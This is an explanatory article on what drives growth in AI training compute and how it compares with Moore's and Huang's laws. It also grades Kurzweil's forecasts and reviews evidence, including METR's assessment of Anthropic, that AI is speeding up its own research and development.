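Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in the computation that companies use to train leading AI models. Most of the growth comes from buying more chips and running them for longer. If chips improve at the rate of Moore's Law, a forecast of AI progress that assumed Huang's law will therefore be off by less than the gap between the two laws suggests. Kurzweil's feedback loop could matter more. By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, though most of it was based on one company's data.

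### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters track it because models trained with more of it have generally performed better. Epoch AI used 63 models published since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute when it appeared, to estimate what drove the growth in training compute.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
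|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | About a quarter |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | About 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | About a third |

The three factors multiply, so each one's share of the growth is based on its logarithm. Together they give growth of about 3.65-fold a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate is 4.2-fold, and the two differ because some models are missing some of the figures. Chips may also have come closer to their peak speed over time, but Epoch AI had data on this for only 22 models and left it out.

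Growth of 1.41-fold a year is a doubling every two years, which is the pace of Moore's Law. Epoch AI measured each chip in the number format that developers used for training, so the figure could have included a large gain from shorter formats. But the series starts in 2018, just after the first tensor cores arrived. When Epoch AI started it in 2017 instead, chip speed grew 1.6-fold a year, probably because the longer period includes more of that gain.

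The newest figures show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Higher spending therefore accounts for nearly 80% of the growth. The remaining factor of 1.43 comes from more computing per dollar. Epoch AI separately estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown at a similar rate, 1.49-fold a year since 2023 after inflation. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300.

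### Moore's pace or Huang's?

Suppose the number of chips and the length of training runs keep growing at the rates in the table above, and only the pace of chip improvement changes.

| Chip speed | Growth in training compute per year | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 2.6-fold | 7.3 years |
| Doubles every two years (Moore's Law) | 3.7-fold | 5.3 years |
| Doubles every year (Huang's law) | 5.2-fold | 4.2 years |

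Over a decade, chips that follow Huang's law become 32 times as fast as chips that follow Moore's. Yet a thousandfold increase in training compute takes only a little over a year longer at Moore's pace, because the other two factors account for most of the growth. Any increase takes about 27% longer at that pace, so the delay is greater for larger increases.

The length of training runs matters slightly more. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Training runs for leading models will reach that length around 2027 if the trend continues. If runs then stop getting longer and chips improve at the pace of Moore's law, training compute will grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold.

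The supply of chips is another limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A few companies have grown faster by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the share that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used in 2025 at only 20 to 30%. As Epoch AI points out, their growth will depend more directly on total production once they use most of the supply.

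Chip improvement would then matter more to forecasts. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, better chips account for about 44% of the growth instead of a quarter.

### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, 2019 and 2029

Kurzweil published detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2010 he graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of 147, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct.

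Others have given him much lower marks. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies predictions about AI, began *Assessing Kurzweil* by grading ten randomly chosen 2009 predictions. He judged five at least partly true and four at least partly false, and could not classify one. He then recruited volunteers to grade the rest. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also used the predictions as a case study.

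These scores depend heavily on the grading rule. Armstrong gave Kurzweil a score of at least 50%, but one reader gave him 10 to 20% because the reader required every part of a prediction to be right. That rule is hard on predictions with several parts. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of coming true, all three will come true only 34% of the time. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score.

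The assessment for 2019 was larger. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 predictions on a five-step scale from true to false, and 24 of them graded the whole list, for a total of 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

| Grade | Share of predictions |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
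| False | 52% |

Kurzweil did considerably worse than he had for 2009. Many of the failures involved virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include convincing three-dimensional images and fully realistic simulated touch to be widely available. Predictions like these tend to fail together, so the list amounts to fewer than 105 independent tests. These failures are also better evidence of how well he understood what companies would build and people would buy than of how computing grew.

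Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and a fully general one in October 2032, so his date falls between the two. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 were far more cautious. Their median date was 2050, assuming that general AI arrives this century, and a panel of forecasters with strong records said 2047. The institute used a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also thinks its median expert has been underestimating progress.

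If Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 proves right, it will be partly because of growth in spending, which his formula left out. In 2025, $1,000 bought about a sixtieth of the computing that the formula predicted, even counting 4-bit arithmetic. AI companies made up for the shortfall by spending far more than $1,000. At 3.5-fold growth a year, spending on a training run rises sixtyfold in a little over three years.

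### How much has AI improved its own code and chips?

Google DeepMind has published some of the clearest examples. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the ones that work. All figures for the gains below come from the company.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain |
|---|---|
| A matrix-multiplication routine for training Google's Gemini models | 23% faster |
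| Total training time for Gemini | 1% shorter |
| A widely used routine for running language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |

The first two rows describe the same change. A routine that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time. If that shortens the whole training run by 1%, the routine must have taken up about 5% of it. AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. Google did not say how much faster or more efficient the change made the chip.

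These are real examples of Kurzweil's loop, since Google used an AI model to make its next models cheaper to train. But the gains are tiny compared with the growth from spending. When training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by 1% about every two days. Each improvement also helps only once, so the loop can have a large effect only if AI systems keep finding many more.

### A single step in 2024

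If AI were speeding up its own development by more each year, scores on measures of AI ability should rise faster and faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This large acceleration seems to have been a single step, since Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. At that rate, it gains 28 points in two years. If the rate had started at 14 points a year and doubled over the two years, the gain would have been 40 points. The 12-point difference is larger than the uncertainty in a typical score, so continued acceleration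 on that scale should be visible.

Epoch AI also compared how well several curves fit four measures of AI ability. Progress had sped up on three of them, and two straight lines with a single break fit those three better than a hyperbola or the other curves did. Nagy and colleagues found a similar result for the price of computing, although they could not tell from their data which curve was best.

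The timing suggests that AI feedback did not cause the step, because AI tools were not yet helping researchers much. The step roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. It therefore looks more like what Kurzweil calls a new paradigm.

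Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable. A point on the index also has no natural meaning, so a straight line could hide acceleration in something people care about more. Growth in the length of task that AI systems can complete also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. This supports the finding, but both measures rely on tests with clear right answers and may share the same flaws.

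### Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025

Stronger evidence for the feedback loop comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period falls almost entirely after the 2024 step, so the new speed-up is in addition to that step.

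METR's central figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other uncertainties. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, although it considered that number very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

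Other measures give much larger numbers, but most come from the company and describe the amount of work rather than the rate of progress.

| Measure | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per contributor per day, spring 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8-fold | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
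| Staff members' productivity with the best internal model | About 12-fold | Staff, in informal polls |
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9-fold | METR, from Anthropic's data |

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that eight times as much code implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. In a simple economic model where code accounts for a third of research input and everything else stays the same, an eightfold increase in code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, which may not be true, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

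The staff polls are even weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the twelvefold figure was double what employees had reported a few months earlier. METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered quickly, and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had also objected to the small sample and question framing in an earlier Anthropic survey.

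METR's own estimate has a different weakness. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this criticism in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster too. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

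METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the speed-up look too large.

METR's finding is compatible with the steady public index. METR included models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no faster trend. A company that started from behind can also speed up relative to its own past without moving the industry's best score much.

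### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI. In September 2026, the company reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with the model) that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up, and it estimated the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more. In the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the estimate was 1.7-fold. METR's estimate was higher because it had data from newer models.

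METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its position in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that the model probably does not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The second statement is therefore partly a forecast and should not be treated as a measurement of a completed doubling.

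### Can the loop sustain itself?

Even a real doubling would not prove that AI progress can keep accelerating on its own. Suppose a better model speeds up research by 10%, the extra progress adds another 5%, that adds another 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to 20%, twice the original improvement, and any further gains would require another improvement from outside this feedback loop. The acceleration would continue on its own if each round added more than the one before.

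In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself. METR's later report shows a larger effect than many people expected, but it doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff, computers and spending were all growing during the period. The company's spending on computing has been rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In Kurzweil's model, too, growth accelerates because spending rises.

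METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. Humans still directed the work, and Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

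AI systems could be less than a year from improving themselves without human help, thezvi suggests, based on a simple extrapolation. But the trend has only about a year of data behind it, and the 2024 step shows how a jump can look like the start of a steeper curve. Software improvements can take effect within days, while new chips need a factory to make them, and Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre takes about two years to build. Self-improvement that relies mainly on software could therefore speed up well before chips do, and then be held back by them.

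Training runs are expected to stop getting longer around 2027, which may provide a test. If training compute then grows more slowly but AI progress keeps its pace, better AI research tools will probably be part of the reason.
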